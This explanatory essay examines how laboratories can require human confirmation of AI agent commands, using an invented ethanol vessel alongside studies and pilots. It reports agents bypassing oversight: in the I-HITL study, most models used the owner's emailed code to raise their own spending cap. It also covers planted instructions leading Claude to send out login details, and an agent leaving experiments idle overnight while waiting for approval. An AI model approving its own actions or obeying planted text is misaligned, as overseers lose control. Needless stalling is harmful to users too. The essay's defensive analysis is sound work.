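Suppose 1 command in 10,000 is harmful (p), the person catches 60% of harmful commands (q), an accident costs $50,000 (L) and a confirmation request costs $2 (c). Asking then saves an expected p × q × L = $3 per command, $1 more than the request costs. If earlier checks have cut p to 1 in a million, the expected saving is only 3 cents, so asking is not worthwhile. The break-even point is p = c/(q × L), or 1 in 15,000.

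Good automatic checks therefore reduce the need for confirmation, but they leave the person to catch the plausible errors. The value of q should describe those errors. It may be low for a misplaced decimal that keeps the setting within the limits, and high for an error visible in the room, like a missing glass plate.

The rule also treats q as fixed, although q falls as the number of requests grows. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 commands is harmful overall, and that 20 of the agent's 1,000 daily commands carry half of the danger. The figures for q are invented.

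| Requests per day | q | Accidents prevented per day | Expected saving per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 commands | 0.1 | 0.01 | $500 | $2,000 |
| The 20 riskiest | 0.6 | 0.03 | $1,500 | $40 |

With these numbers, asking less often prevents three times as many accidents. The result depends on how fast attention falls, so q should be measured with real approvers.

The cost c should include mistaken refusals as well as the approver's time. If a person wrongly refuses 1 good command in 100 and each mistake wastes $50 of work, that adds 50 cents per request.

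The rule is hard to apply when p is unknown, as it is for most new uses of an agent. If n commands have all been harmless, the usual 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. After 1,000 harmless commands, p could therefore still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which is 45 times the break-even value. The laboratory would need about 45,000 harmless commands of the same kind before that record alone justified no longer asking a person to confirm, and it would have to restart the count after changing the model, solvent or pump.

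The formula should not include injuries. If it did, a laboratory could justify skipping a $2 confirmation by putting a low price on a burnt hand, and the person with the burn may not be the one who saves the $2. A command that can injure someone needs a protection that doesn't depend on a person's attention, such as an interlock that keeps the heater off while the lid is open. Confirmation can supplement that protection but should not replace it.

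### Sorting the vessel's commands

Few laboratories can estimate p for every command, but they can sort commands by four properties that are easier to judge:

- reversibility: whether anyone can undo the effect
- severity: how bad the worst likely outcome is
- novelty: whether this combination of device, material and range has run before
- uncertainty: whether the readings are fresh and agree with each other

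Commands fall into three groups. Automatic commands run once they pass the validation layer, and confirmed commands also need a person's approval. Forbidden commands fail even if a person approves the agent's request. A person with a good reason to run one issues it directly, from an account the agent cannot use. This takes more effort than clicking to approve, so the person is less likely to do it absent-mindedly.

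| Command to the vessel | Deciding property | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Read the temperature | It changes nothing | Automatic |
| Switch the heater off, with plain ethanol | It leads to the safe state, and waiting adds danger | Automatic |
| Set 65 °C in a recipe that has run many times | The vessel can cool again | Automatic |
| Set 65 °C for the first time with a new solvent | Novelty: the process limit may be wrong | Confirmed |
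| Pump in 20 mL of a feed that reacts | Nobody can take the feed back out | Confirmed |
| Repeat a 50 mL dose after a lost reply | Uncertainty: the first dose may have arrived | Confirmed, after a look at the level |
| Raise the 70 °C process limit | Severity: it weakens the protection for every later command | Forbidden |
| Heat with the lid open | Severity: it could injure someone | Forbidden |

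The 65 °C setpoint appears in two groups, so sorting commands by function name is not enough. The software also needs data on what the vessel holds and whether the recipe has run before.

Existing systems require confirmation for different kinds of command. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the simplest rule. Their agent has more than 40 tools, and those that only read run automatically, while any that change something need approval. This rule is easy to enforce, but at the vessel it would delay switching the heater off and require approval for every small adjustment. Penkov and colleagues base confirmation on novelty in their mirror-coating work. A person has to authorise any new pair of materials and any change of target, which is the block of material that the machine deposits. This is a project policy that the machine's software does not enforce.

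The set of commands that need confirmation can also change with experience. In the scanning tunnelling microscope experiments, Cheng and colleagues at first had the agent ask permission before it acted. The operator taught it procedures, corrected it and later let it work more freely. Tang and colleagues similarly recommend starting an agent on restricted, lower-risk tasks and widening its scope as it meets safety measures. By the arithmetic above, this wider permission should lapse when the model or the equipment changes.

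An agent can also decide when to ask. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, and reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. This helps when the agent notices that it lacks information. But an agent that has settled on a wrong diagnosis, as Claude did with the foam at Genentech, has no reason to ask. The laboratory's rules should therefore require confirmation of important commands, whether or not the agent reports any doubt.

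### What a request should contain

A confirmation request that reads "Allow the agent to use the pump?" gives the chemist almost nothing to check. The table shows a fuller request for the dose of reacting feed and the best source for each part.

| Part of the request | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Feed pump on the ethanol vessel, left fume hood | Driver |
| Old and new value | From 0 to 10 mL per minute for 2 minutes, 20 mL in total | Driver and the exact command |
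| Reason | Step 4 of the recipe adds the feed | Agent |
| Predicted effect | Level rises from 80 to 100 mL out of 150, temperature from 60 to about 64 °C | Simulation |
| Current state | 60 °C, measured 2 seconds ago, stirrer on, lid closed | Sensors |
| Expiry | 60 seconds | Laboratory's rules |
| If nobody answers | Pump stays off, heater holds 60 °C | Laboratory's rules |

The old value exposes errors of scale. "25 mL per minute" looks ordinary alone, but "from 2.5 to 25 mL per minute" shows a tenfold jump. Units let the chemist notice that 72 °C should have been 72 °F. The chemist can also compare the predicted effect with what happens in the vessel afterwards.

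The model should write only the reason in a confirmation request. If the agent writes the whole request, the text will repeat any mistake it has made about the machine instead of exposing it, and planted text could make a dangerous command sound routine. Giving reasons can also help the agent, not just the chemist. In the X-ray microscopy system *EAA*, the developers found that telling the agent to explain every tool call made its calls more reliable over a long task.

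The expiry time, like that of a sensor reading, depends on how fast the machine can change. Here a controller holds the vessel at 60 °C, so a minute's wait does little harm. The driver should still check the state again after the chemist approves, and the approval should cover only the exact command the chemist saw.

If a chemist doesn't answer a confirmation request, the agent has to treat that as a refusal, because the chemist may have left the room. For most commands, refusal means nothing changes. But if a reaction is already under way, doing nothing may be dangerous, so the request should name the safe state the machine will go to if the chemist doesn't confirm.

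An open question sometimes works better than a yes-or-no prompt. The agent that Angelopoulos and colleagues built can ask the scientist up to ten questions when a request is ambiguous, each with suggested answers and a field for a different one. A chemist has to look at the vessel to answer "Which liquid is in the vessel?" but may say yes to "Is the liquid correct?" without checking. The request also has to reach someone qualified to answer it. In the AutoLabs tests, some procedures were less accurate when people without chemistry training answered than when the system received an automatic reply.

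### Confirmation in the Model Context Protocol

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It also says that applications should show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and present confirmation prompts. The program that sends the calls should ask the user before "sensitive operations" and show the parameters first. These are all recommendations, and the specification states that the protocol does not require any particular way of involving the user. A harness can therefore run every heater command without asking and still comply.

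A server can also request input in the middle of a call. Suppose the agent calls the pump's tool for 20 mL. The server responds with a short form, which the harness shows to the chemist. The harness then repeats the call with the answer attached. The laboratory can therefore use its own server to set which doses need approval. But the answer comes back through the harness, so the server cannot verify that a person gave it.

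Labels on tools help a harness decide when to ask a person to confirm a command. A server can label whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with the outside world (Model Context Protocol blog, March 2026). A tool without labels counts as the worst case on all four. A harness might run a read-only tool from a trusted server automatically and ask before running a destructive one.

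The labels suit files better than machines. The blog advises developers to mark tools that only add things as non-destructive. A programmer could apply that to a pump, because it adds liquid, and so remove the warning from an irreversible dose. A label also covers the whole tool, so `set_temperature` has the same label for 30 °C and 69 °C.

The protocol calls the labels hints because a server can mislabel its tools, and a harness must not rely on the labels unless the server is trusted. Many servers leave them out, harnesses differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults, and in March no MCP client showed the labels in its approval prompts. The blog adds that developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and to rely on sandboxes, which isolate the agent's software. A sandbox protects the computer, but it does not prevent the agent from overheating a vessel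 it has permission to heat.

### Door locks and laboratory code

Smart-home companies treat opposite commands differently, because locking a door is usually safer than unlocking it. Under Google's *Secondary User Verification*, the rules for devices that work with Google Assistant, a product can be certified only if it asks for a PIN before it unlocks a door, disarms an alarm or turns off a security camera. Locking a door requires at most a yes-or-no confirmation. Google also lets manufacturers vary the check with the situation, for instance by skipping it when the owner's key fob is near the door. For an air conditioner, the assistant can ask whether the user really wants to set the heating to 28 degrees. This question includes the device and the new temperature but not the old one.

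Alexa can't unlock doors until the user enables the feature in the app. According to Consumer Reports, when the feature came out, users had to re-enter their account password, set a PIN and say the PIN each time they wanted to unlock a door. Saying a PIN takes more thought than saying "yes", and it stops a visitor who doesn't know the PIN. But anyone within earshot can learn the PIN, as can software that handles the conversation. An agent that has received the PIN once could send it again.

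Laboratory systems mostly reserve confirmation for code. In *EAA*, users can require approval for any tool, but by default only the tools that run Python or system commands need it. Motor moves run without approval by default because fixed range checks already cover them. This fits the decision rule, since a range check lowers p for a motor move but does much less for a program that could do almost anything.

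The system in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* has three modes. In "safe" mode the agent can only read. In "unsafe" mode it can change settings by running code in a shared notebook, but the scientist has to approve each run in a dialog box. "Dangerous" mode approves everything automatically and is meant for simulations and well-understood operating ranges. In "unsafe" mode the scientist has to approve Python code rather than a plain statement of the old and new setpoints, and a loop in that code can hide the value that reaches the device. All 1,850 test runs used "dangerous" mode, so they don't show whether the dialog boxes catch mistakes.

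Approving a whole plan at once reduces the number of confirmation requests. The particle accelerator agent in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* writes out its complete plan before it calls any tool, and operators can choose to approve the plan before it runs. Anthropic's coding tool has a similar option. A plan shows the purpose of the commands better than the individual commands do, but it can't give values that depend on later measurements. For the vessel, the chemist could approve bounds along with the plan, such as "at most 65 °C and 40 mL in total", and the validation layer could enforce them.

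Some approvals cover far more than a plan. When an outside program asks to join the X-ray platform Lightfall, the user has to approve the request, which fails if the user doesn't answer within a short time. But one approval gives the program the user's own permissions for the rest of the session, as Pandolfi and colleagues describe.

### What I-HITL proves

Requiring a person's approval does not protect against an agent that can give the approval itself. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a digital wallet. Agents had to pay three invoices, but the wallet's daily spending cap covered only one. Raising the cap required a one-time code that the wallet company emailed to the owner, and the agents could read the owner's email. With no attacker involved, nine of ten models used the code to raise the cap in at least one of 20 runs, and only Claude Opus 5.5 never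 did. A laboratory that emails approval codes to an inbox its agent reads has the same weakness.

Inalienable human-in-the-loop (I-HITL) defines secure approval for cases where the agent has taken over the computer the person is using. It requires that an honest person's approval get through, and that the service that carries out commands never accept an approval the person did not give for that exact command.

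Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can meet both requirements if all communication runs through the agent's computer. Suppose the chemist approves doses on a laptop that the agent controls. The agent can read everything the chemist sees and alter everything the chemist sends, so it can work out what an approval looks like and send one itself. The pump's server would receive the same message as if the chemist had approved the dose. The proof assumes that the chemist and the server share no secret beforehand, but a password would not help for long, because the agent could read it once the chemist typed it on the laptop.

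The remedy is a trusted device outside the agent's control, with protected links to both the person and the service. The link to the person must let the device either display something the agent can't read or receive an input the agent can't forge. To protect the link to the service, the device in practice has to prove that it generated its own secret key, which many devices cannot do. Breckenridge and colleagues call a method weak if it fails once the user deliberately gives the agent the means to approve, and strong if it holds even then.

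| Method of approval | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code by email, text message or authenticator app | Fails | Other software may be able to read the code |
| Ordinary "approve" notification on a phone | Fails | The service cannot verify which device holds the key |
| Security key with a button but no screen | Fails | A press shows that someone agreed, but not to what |
| Hardware wallet whose key the owner can copy | Weak | The owner can give the key to the agent |
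| Hardware wallet with a key nobody can copy | Strong | The wallet's own screen shows the command |
| Countersign, the team's phone app | Strong | The app shows the command, and the phone signs it after a biometric check |

The hardware wallets would need a purpose-built app to work this way. Countersign depends on the phone's operating system being intact. The service can check this on Android when the user approves a command, but not on an iPhone.

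In the vessel example, the validation layer would act as the service. It would have to run on a computer that the agent does not control and be the only path to the pump. The chemist's phone would show "20 mL of feed into the ethanol vessel", the chemist would approve it with a fingerprint, and the validation layer would run only that command. If the approval method is strong, the chemist could not later claim that the agent had forged the approval.

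The proof leaves several practical problems to the laboratory. It does not cover replay, so each request needs a unique number, or the agent could use one approval for two identical doses. It also does not cover the order in which approvals arrive. If the chemist approves "start the cooling" and "start the feed", the agent could hold back the first approval and deliver the second. Finally, it assumes that the agent cannot touch the trusted device. This is reasonable in ordinary wallet use but less so when the agent controls a robot arm, so a hardware wallet with a confirm button should stay out of the arm's reach.

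Breckenridge and colleagues also leave open which commands need approval and whether the person understands the request before approving it. If a chemist uses the fingerprint sensor without reading the screen, I-HITL counts the approval as valid, even if the dose is ten times too large.

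## How well human approval works in practice

A fingerprint shows that someone approved a dose, but not that they read the request. The best figures on how people handle approval requests come from coding agents, which may ask a developer for permission hundreds of times in a session. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. This decline in attention, known as approval fatigue, appeared within weeks of the launch.

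Experienced users let the software approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They watch for trouble instead of checking each step. This works badly for the ethanol vessel, because an interruption may come too late to keep the ethanol from boiling and cannot undo a dose.

Some users switch off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that user review was a factor in 105. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that contained too little information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run. A request to run `calibrate.py` on the vessel would have the same weakness.

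*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which drew on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitored an agent depended partly on time and fatigue. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people, found that participants often stopped checking an agent's work properly without realizing it. A laboratory therefore can't rely on asking its approvers whether they still read the requests.

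But the 93% approval rate does not show how many dangerous requests users approved. If 7% of the requests were dangerous and users refused exactly those, they would have approved 93% without making a mistake.

### Infusion pumps and justified overrides

Hospitals have the same difficulty with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate. Many pumps store dose limits for each drug. Above a hard limit, the pump will not start until the nurse enters a different dose. Above a soft limit, it displays a warning, and the nurse can correct the dose or override the warning.

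Nurses commonly override a pump's soft limits, often with good reason. A patient who has taken opioids for years may need more than the usual dose, and the doctor may have ordered it deliberately. But a nurse who types 25 instead of 2.5 and confirms the warning out of habit has missed a dangerous error. The pump's log may record both overrides the same way.

The table compares two invented wards with the same override rate.

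| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-limit warnings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous doses among them | 50 | 50 |
| Warnings overridden | 900 | 900 |
| Dangerous doses overridden | 5 | 45 |
| Share of dangers missed | 10% | 90% |

The nurses in ward B override nine in ten warnings, whether or not the dose is dangerous. The hospital can discover this only by comparing the overrides with the doctors' orders and the patients' needs.

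Such a comparison also shows which limits to change. If nearly all overrides of a soft limit are justified, the limit is too tight and produces needless warnings. If no patient could need a certain dose, the limit at that dose should be hard. For the ethanol vessel, 70 °C could be a hard limit, with a soft limit at 60 °C above which the software asks the chemist to confirm. Neither limit would help if someone could bypass the validation layer, just as a pump's drug limits do not protect a patient if the nurse runs the pump without selecting the drug.

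### Two experiments with reviewers

An experiment can directly measure how often people miss dangerous requests because the researchers know which requests are bad. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 action requests from an office agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

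Many of the violations could not be detected from the request alone. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Because of planted text, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted. Similarly, a fourth 50 mL dose won't fit in a vessel that started with room for 150 mL, but the request for it looks the same as the first three.

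Each group of 20 people used a different display.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact parameters | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Parameters, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

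Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. The last display, the combined statement, only reorganised them. Its adjusted advantage over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The combined statement did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Both groups approved 7 of 30 such requests.

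In real use, far fewer than half of requests are dangerous. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and people refuse at the same rates as in the experiment. With the last display, they catch between seven and eight of the dangerous requests and refuse about 140 harmless ones. With the short description, they catch between four and five and refuse about 83 harmless ones. Either way, they refuse about 18 harmless requests for every dangerous one they catch. Real approvers would probably learn to refuse less often, and would then miss more dangerous requests.

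*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a language model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

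| Arrangement | Requests per person | Out-of-task requests approved | Out-of-task actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18 | 40% | 40% |
| A model reviews first | 10 | 46% | 46% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

The third group chose "ask", a seemingly cautious middle setting, for 114 of its 140 rules. This only postponed most decisions until the task, when the group's members approved two thirds of the out-of-task requests. The experiment can't show why this group approved more, because its members answered only the requests that their own rules had sent back to them, and some joined in a later round of recruitment without random assignment. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

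As with the pumps, some of these approvals broke the rule but were harmless. For example, 88% of the first group approved an out-of-task call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that call, the group's approval rate falls from 40% to 32%.

The second group received almost half as many requests as the first but was no more careful. This is weak evidence against reducing requests, because sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue to build up. The result does suggest that a short list of requests won't make people careful if they don't think the actions are risky.

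### Trusting the checks, and being deceived

People also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that some developers treat passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. A chemist could similarly trust a confirmation request marked "limits checked, simulation passed", even if both checks used the wrong boiling point. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers in this way, although they did not test one.

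An attacker may also deceive the person who approves the agent's actions. In a February 2026 security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to send secret login details to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The employee had started the task believing it was routine. A chemist who pastes in a colleague's recipe could likewise approve a wrong temperature because the recipe contains it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on what the agent could reach would have stopped the attack in the exercise.

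An approval step also can't prevent anything that happens before it. Researchers outside Anthropic reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed settings from a downloaded folder before asking whether the user trusted it. Device software can have a similar fault. Many motorised instruments move to a reference position when they start up, so connecting one could set it moving before anyone has approved a command.

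### QuEra's laser and the overnight pauses

QuEra's quantum computers use lasers that must stay at exact frequencies. Feedback circuits hold each laser at its frequency, a state called a lock. A strong disturbance can break the lock and stop the machine. An expert then needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore the lock, sometimes after driving to the laboratory at night. In spring 2026, the company gave Claude control of a laser test bed through the Model Hardware Standard (MHS). QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) values the hardware at roughly $0.7 million and reports that people set the bounds, which the MHS software enforces independently of the model.

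The agent had to write a recovery script. noze describes a loop of four roles, each filled by a fresh instance of Claude. One proposed a change, one wrote it into the script, one ran the script on the laser, and one read the log and decided what to try next. The loop ran hundreds of times overnight. QuEra's laser specialist, Evgeny Ostroumov, stopped the agent more than once from pursuing results that only looked right. QuEra writes that people reviewed every step, but since nobody was present overnight, some of that review must have come afterwards.

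A disturbed laser can settle at a neighbouring frequency, where it is stable and the signal from its reference cavity still indicates a lock. The script therefore also requires a separate measurement to confirm the wavelength before it reports success.

In the final test, QuEra caused seven kinds of disturbance 100 times each without giving the script the type. The script restored the correct lock in 695 of the 700 trials, taking 0.9 to 14 seconds. An earlier script written by people had succeeded about 58% of the time and taken around 150 seconds. A condition of the test bed caused all five failures, and the script reported none of them as a success. Over the weeks of the pilot, the laser also jumped to a wrong frequency 43 times on its own, and the script recovered it every time. With only 43 cases, the true failure rate for these jumps could be as high as about 7%. QuEra ran these tests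 itself on one test bed and had not yet moved the script to its working machines.

While developing the script, Claude often stopped for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky. Some experiments then sat idle all night because nobody was there to answer. According to noze, QuEra's team still prefers an overly cautious agent to one that isn't cautious enough.

The blocks worked as a safeguard, but waiting for approval took time away from experiments. In a related task, the agent ran 363 experiments in 16 hours, or one every 2.6 minutes. At that pace, an agent that asks for approval at 11 p.m. and waits until 7 a.m. for an answer misses about 180 experiments. It could lose less time by queuing the risky action for the morning and continuing with work that doesn't depend on it.

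Published accounts of the pilot differ on several points:

- *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* notes that Anthropic's announcement has four specialists spending several months on the earlier script. QuEra gives two to three weeks.
- Anthropic reports that the agent made the lock about ten times quieter, and QuEra reports a fivefold reduction in noise. Anthropic's figure is for the error signal in the feedback circuit and QuEra's is for the laser's frequency, so both may be right.
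- noze counts 363 tuning experiments and QuEra roughly 12,500 evaluations of settings. One experiment may include many evaluations.

The first of the three differences affects how much labour the agent appears to have saved. The accounts agree that there were 695 recoveries.

### Approving a procedure once

The QuEra script runs without a language model, which suggests an alternative to confirming commands one at a time. A person approves a procedure once, along with its bounds and budget. The agent then turns the procedure into a fixed script that runs on its own. For the ethanol vessel, the approval could read: "Heat to at most 65 °C, add at most 40 mL of feed, make at most two attempts within four hours, and otherwise switch off the heater and feed and send a message."

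The approver reviews a fixed script once, thoroughly, instead of hastily reviewing hundreds of requests. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier, a two-hour review costs $120, the same as approving 60 requests at $2 each. The laboratory can also test the script hundreds of times before relying on it. Planted text cannot change the script's steps, and the script cannot add a step from memory. It can also respond in seconds when nobody is in the building.

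However, once a script is approved, nobody looks at the vessel before each command. The script can't detect a bottle of ether beside the heater unless someone has given it a sensor and a rule for that. QuEra criticises its earlier script for handling only the failures its authors had thought of. The new script has the same weakness, although the agent explored many more failures than people would have had time for. Like any stored approval, the script's approval has to lapse when conditions change.

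The person who approves a script must be able to judge it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an earlier finding that code reviewers struggle most with understanding the changes they review. QuEra's script is a decision tree with many branches, which is harder to read than a list of steps. Testing the script on the hardware with deliberate faults therefore gives better evidence than only reading it.

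An agent can also stay in control within an approved budget. QuEra still has Claude tune the laser's twelve feedback settings itself. When a setting broke the lock, the software detected this and restored the previous one, and none of the roughly 12,500 evaluations made the laser jump to a wrong frequency. Asking a person about each one would have been pointless, because a bad setting did little harm and the software could undo it. When tested on a separate instrument that Claude could not use during tuning, Claude's settings performed as well as a specialist's and removed a noise peak near 220 kHz that the specialist had missed. In the ethanol vessel, this kind of trial and error is acceptable only for small temperature changes well below the limit, not for doses.

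### What Carnegie Mellon and Washington delegated

In another MHS pilot, at Carnegie Mellon University, the system blocked six induced faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop.

The agent then ran a dose-response experiment, which measures how an effect changes with concentration, using a dye in place of a drug. The signal saturated at the highest concentrations, and the fitted curve fell short of the required R² of 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). Without asking anyone, the agent discarded the plate, lowered the top concentration from 200 to 100 µg/mL and repeated the experiment, which produced a good curve.

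The researchers had designed the system to make this decision, and *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* considers it one that an expert would probably have made too. But the essay distinguishes three powers that the agent held: judging whether a result is good enough, using up another plate, and changing the concentration range. The published account does not describe how the limits on these powers were set. The six blocked faults don't help answer that question, because they tested whether the equipment was ready, and a repeat run on ready equipment can still use up an irreplaceable sample.

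Repeating an experiment until it passes can also make a bad method look good. If a faulty method has a 20% chance of producing an acceptable curve by luck, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 36% with two attempts and 67% with five (1 − 0.8⁵). A cap on attempts therefore reduces false passes as well as saving plates, and the record should include the rejected runs. At Carnegie Mellon, the agent had a physical reason for the change because the signal had saturated, so the better curve is unlikely to be due to luck.

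At the University of Washington, an agent watches a reaction that copies DNA through cycles of heating and cooling. When the growth curve reaches the right shape, the agent asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chooses to stop, the agent halts the reaction and has the instrument hold the sample at 4 °C. In its summary, Anthropic says only that the agent halts the procedure at the right moment, and leaves out the researcher's decision.

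The agent does the tedious watching and the researcher makes the judgement, and one well-timed question is unlikely to cause fatigue. But the researcher has to answer promptly, because the reaction presumably continues while the agent waits. For an overnight run, the researcher could decide in advance that the instrument should go to 4 °C if no answer comes within a cycle or two.

Which arrangement is better depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. An agent can reasonably discard a plate of dye, which is cheap, but it should have to ask before discarding a patient's only tissue sample. The essay recommends approving a procedure and a budget of materials in advance and having a person decide on important departures from them. The laboratory then has to define before the run which departures are important. For a dose-response experiment, it might allow one repeat at a lower concentration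 and require approval for a second repeat, a higher concentration or a different sample.

### Reducing approval fatigue

The most direct remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% by running it in a sandbox, where it can change files in the user's workspace without asking but has no network access by default. This figure doesn't measure whether people judged the remaining requests better. Process limits can play a similar role for a device, but cutting requests before setting those limits properly would only remove a safeguard.

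Among ways to improve human approval, displays that give people more information have the strongest experimental support. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people approved unsafe requests less than half as often with the best display as with the worst. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products still show a raw command on a single line. A fuller display takes about twice as long to read, so it suits a few important requests better than hundreds of minor ones.

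Software can review actions before a person does. Claude Code has an "auto mode" that approves safer actions automatically and, by Anthropic's count, catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they run. If the software refuses every action it catches, it blocks about 83% of overeager actions. If it instead asks a person, who refuses 54% of them, as in Yan's second group, only 0.83 × 0.54 = 45% are blocked. The two rates come from different settings, so this result is only an illustration. In general, though, a person who can overrule the automated reviewer will allow some good actions that it would have blocked, and some bad ones too.

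Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitor as an automatic gate, without human approval. It tracks which data went into each file and blocks an action if it finds a violation or lacks the evidence to decide. With one of two small language models as the agent, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with planted instructions, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. When part of the record was missing, the gate blocked far more legitimate work, and the completion rate dropped to 76.7%. They suggest sending undecided cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. For the vessel, software could refuse a dose that clearly exceeds the remaining volume and ask the chemist only when the level sensor has failed.

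All of these methods work only if a request for approval reaches the person. In ArmedAgent, none of the agents paused for confirmation and nothing outside the model required them to, so better approval requests would have made no difference.

A laboratory can measure how well its approvers catch errors by adding test requests that contain known errors. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. For the vessel, a test request could be to raise the feed from 2.5 to 25 mL per minute. The software would discard the command whatever the chemist answered, then tell the chemist it was a test. The error has to lie within the limits, since the validation layer already catches errors outside them.

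The results give an estimate of q, the chance that a person catches a harmful command. If a chemist catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If the chemist gets 20 requests a day and one is a test, collecting even that much evidence takes four working weeks. Tests also make errors more common, which probably keeps people alert, so q may drop again if the tests stop. A few tests should include a wrong prediction from the simulation, to find out whether the chemist relies on it without looking at the vessel.

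The laboratory can then add safeguards against the kinds of error its approvers miss. For example, if they overlook most misplaced decimals, software should refuse any tenfold jump in the feed rate from the agent and require the chemist to enter such a change by hand.

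## Standards, law and responsibility

Lawmakers have written few rules specifically for language models that operate machines. An agent that heats a vessel instead falls under rules on machinery, hazardous chemicals or medicines, and in the EU a general law on AI may also apply. Unlike laws and regulations, which are binding, official guidance is advisory and technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, though a court may treat standards as evidence of good practice.

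### Advice to industrial operators

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, advised operators of critical infrastructure on AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, because AI can make up information and may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone.

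The term "safety decision" is open to interpretation. At the ethanol vessel, it clearly covers deciding that the cut-out tripped by mistake and that the heater may restart. It probably doesn't cover raising the setpoint from 62 to 65 °C, as long as the cut-out works independently. But the agencies separately advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, so they would want some oversight of that adjustment too.

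Several of the agencies' other recommendations suit agents well. Logs should identify the AI separately from human users and other software. Operators should define thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation, and purchase contracts should let them switch off AI features. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. An agent that changes setpoints needs inbound access, so it departs from that advice.

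All of this is voluntary, and CISA and its partners state that the document imposes no requirements.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each command, so an agent could comply while adjusting a heater on its own, provided that someone could supervise and stop it.

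These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A type of system already on the market by the applicable date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The amendment leaves unclear whether replacing the language model inside an agent is such a change.

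It is also hard to tell which agents are high-risk. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. The preamble adds that AI intended only for automation, convenience or better performance has no safety function. Suppose a water company has an agent adjust the sodium hydroxide dose to save money. The agent's purpose isn't safety, but a wrong dose could hurt people, so the second part of the definition may cover it. An older passage in the Act's preamble suggests that it isn't covered, because it describes safety components of infrastructure as components the system can function without.

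Many laboratory agents may fall outside the Act, because it exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

### The Machinery Regulation

The 2026 amendment removed most of the AI Act's direct effect on machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements, including human oversight, to the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. These requirements will cover high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself a machine.

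Those rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Several of its requirements bear on agents even without the additions:

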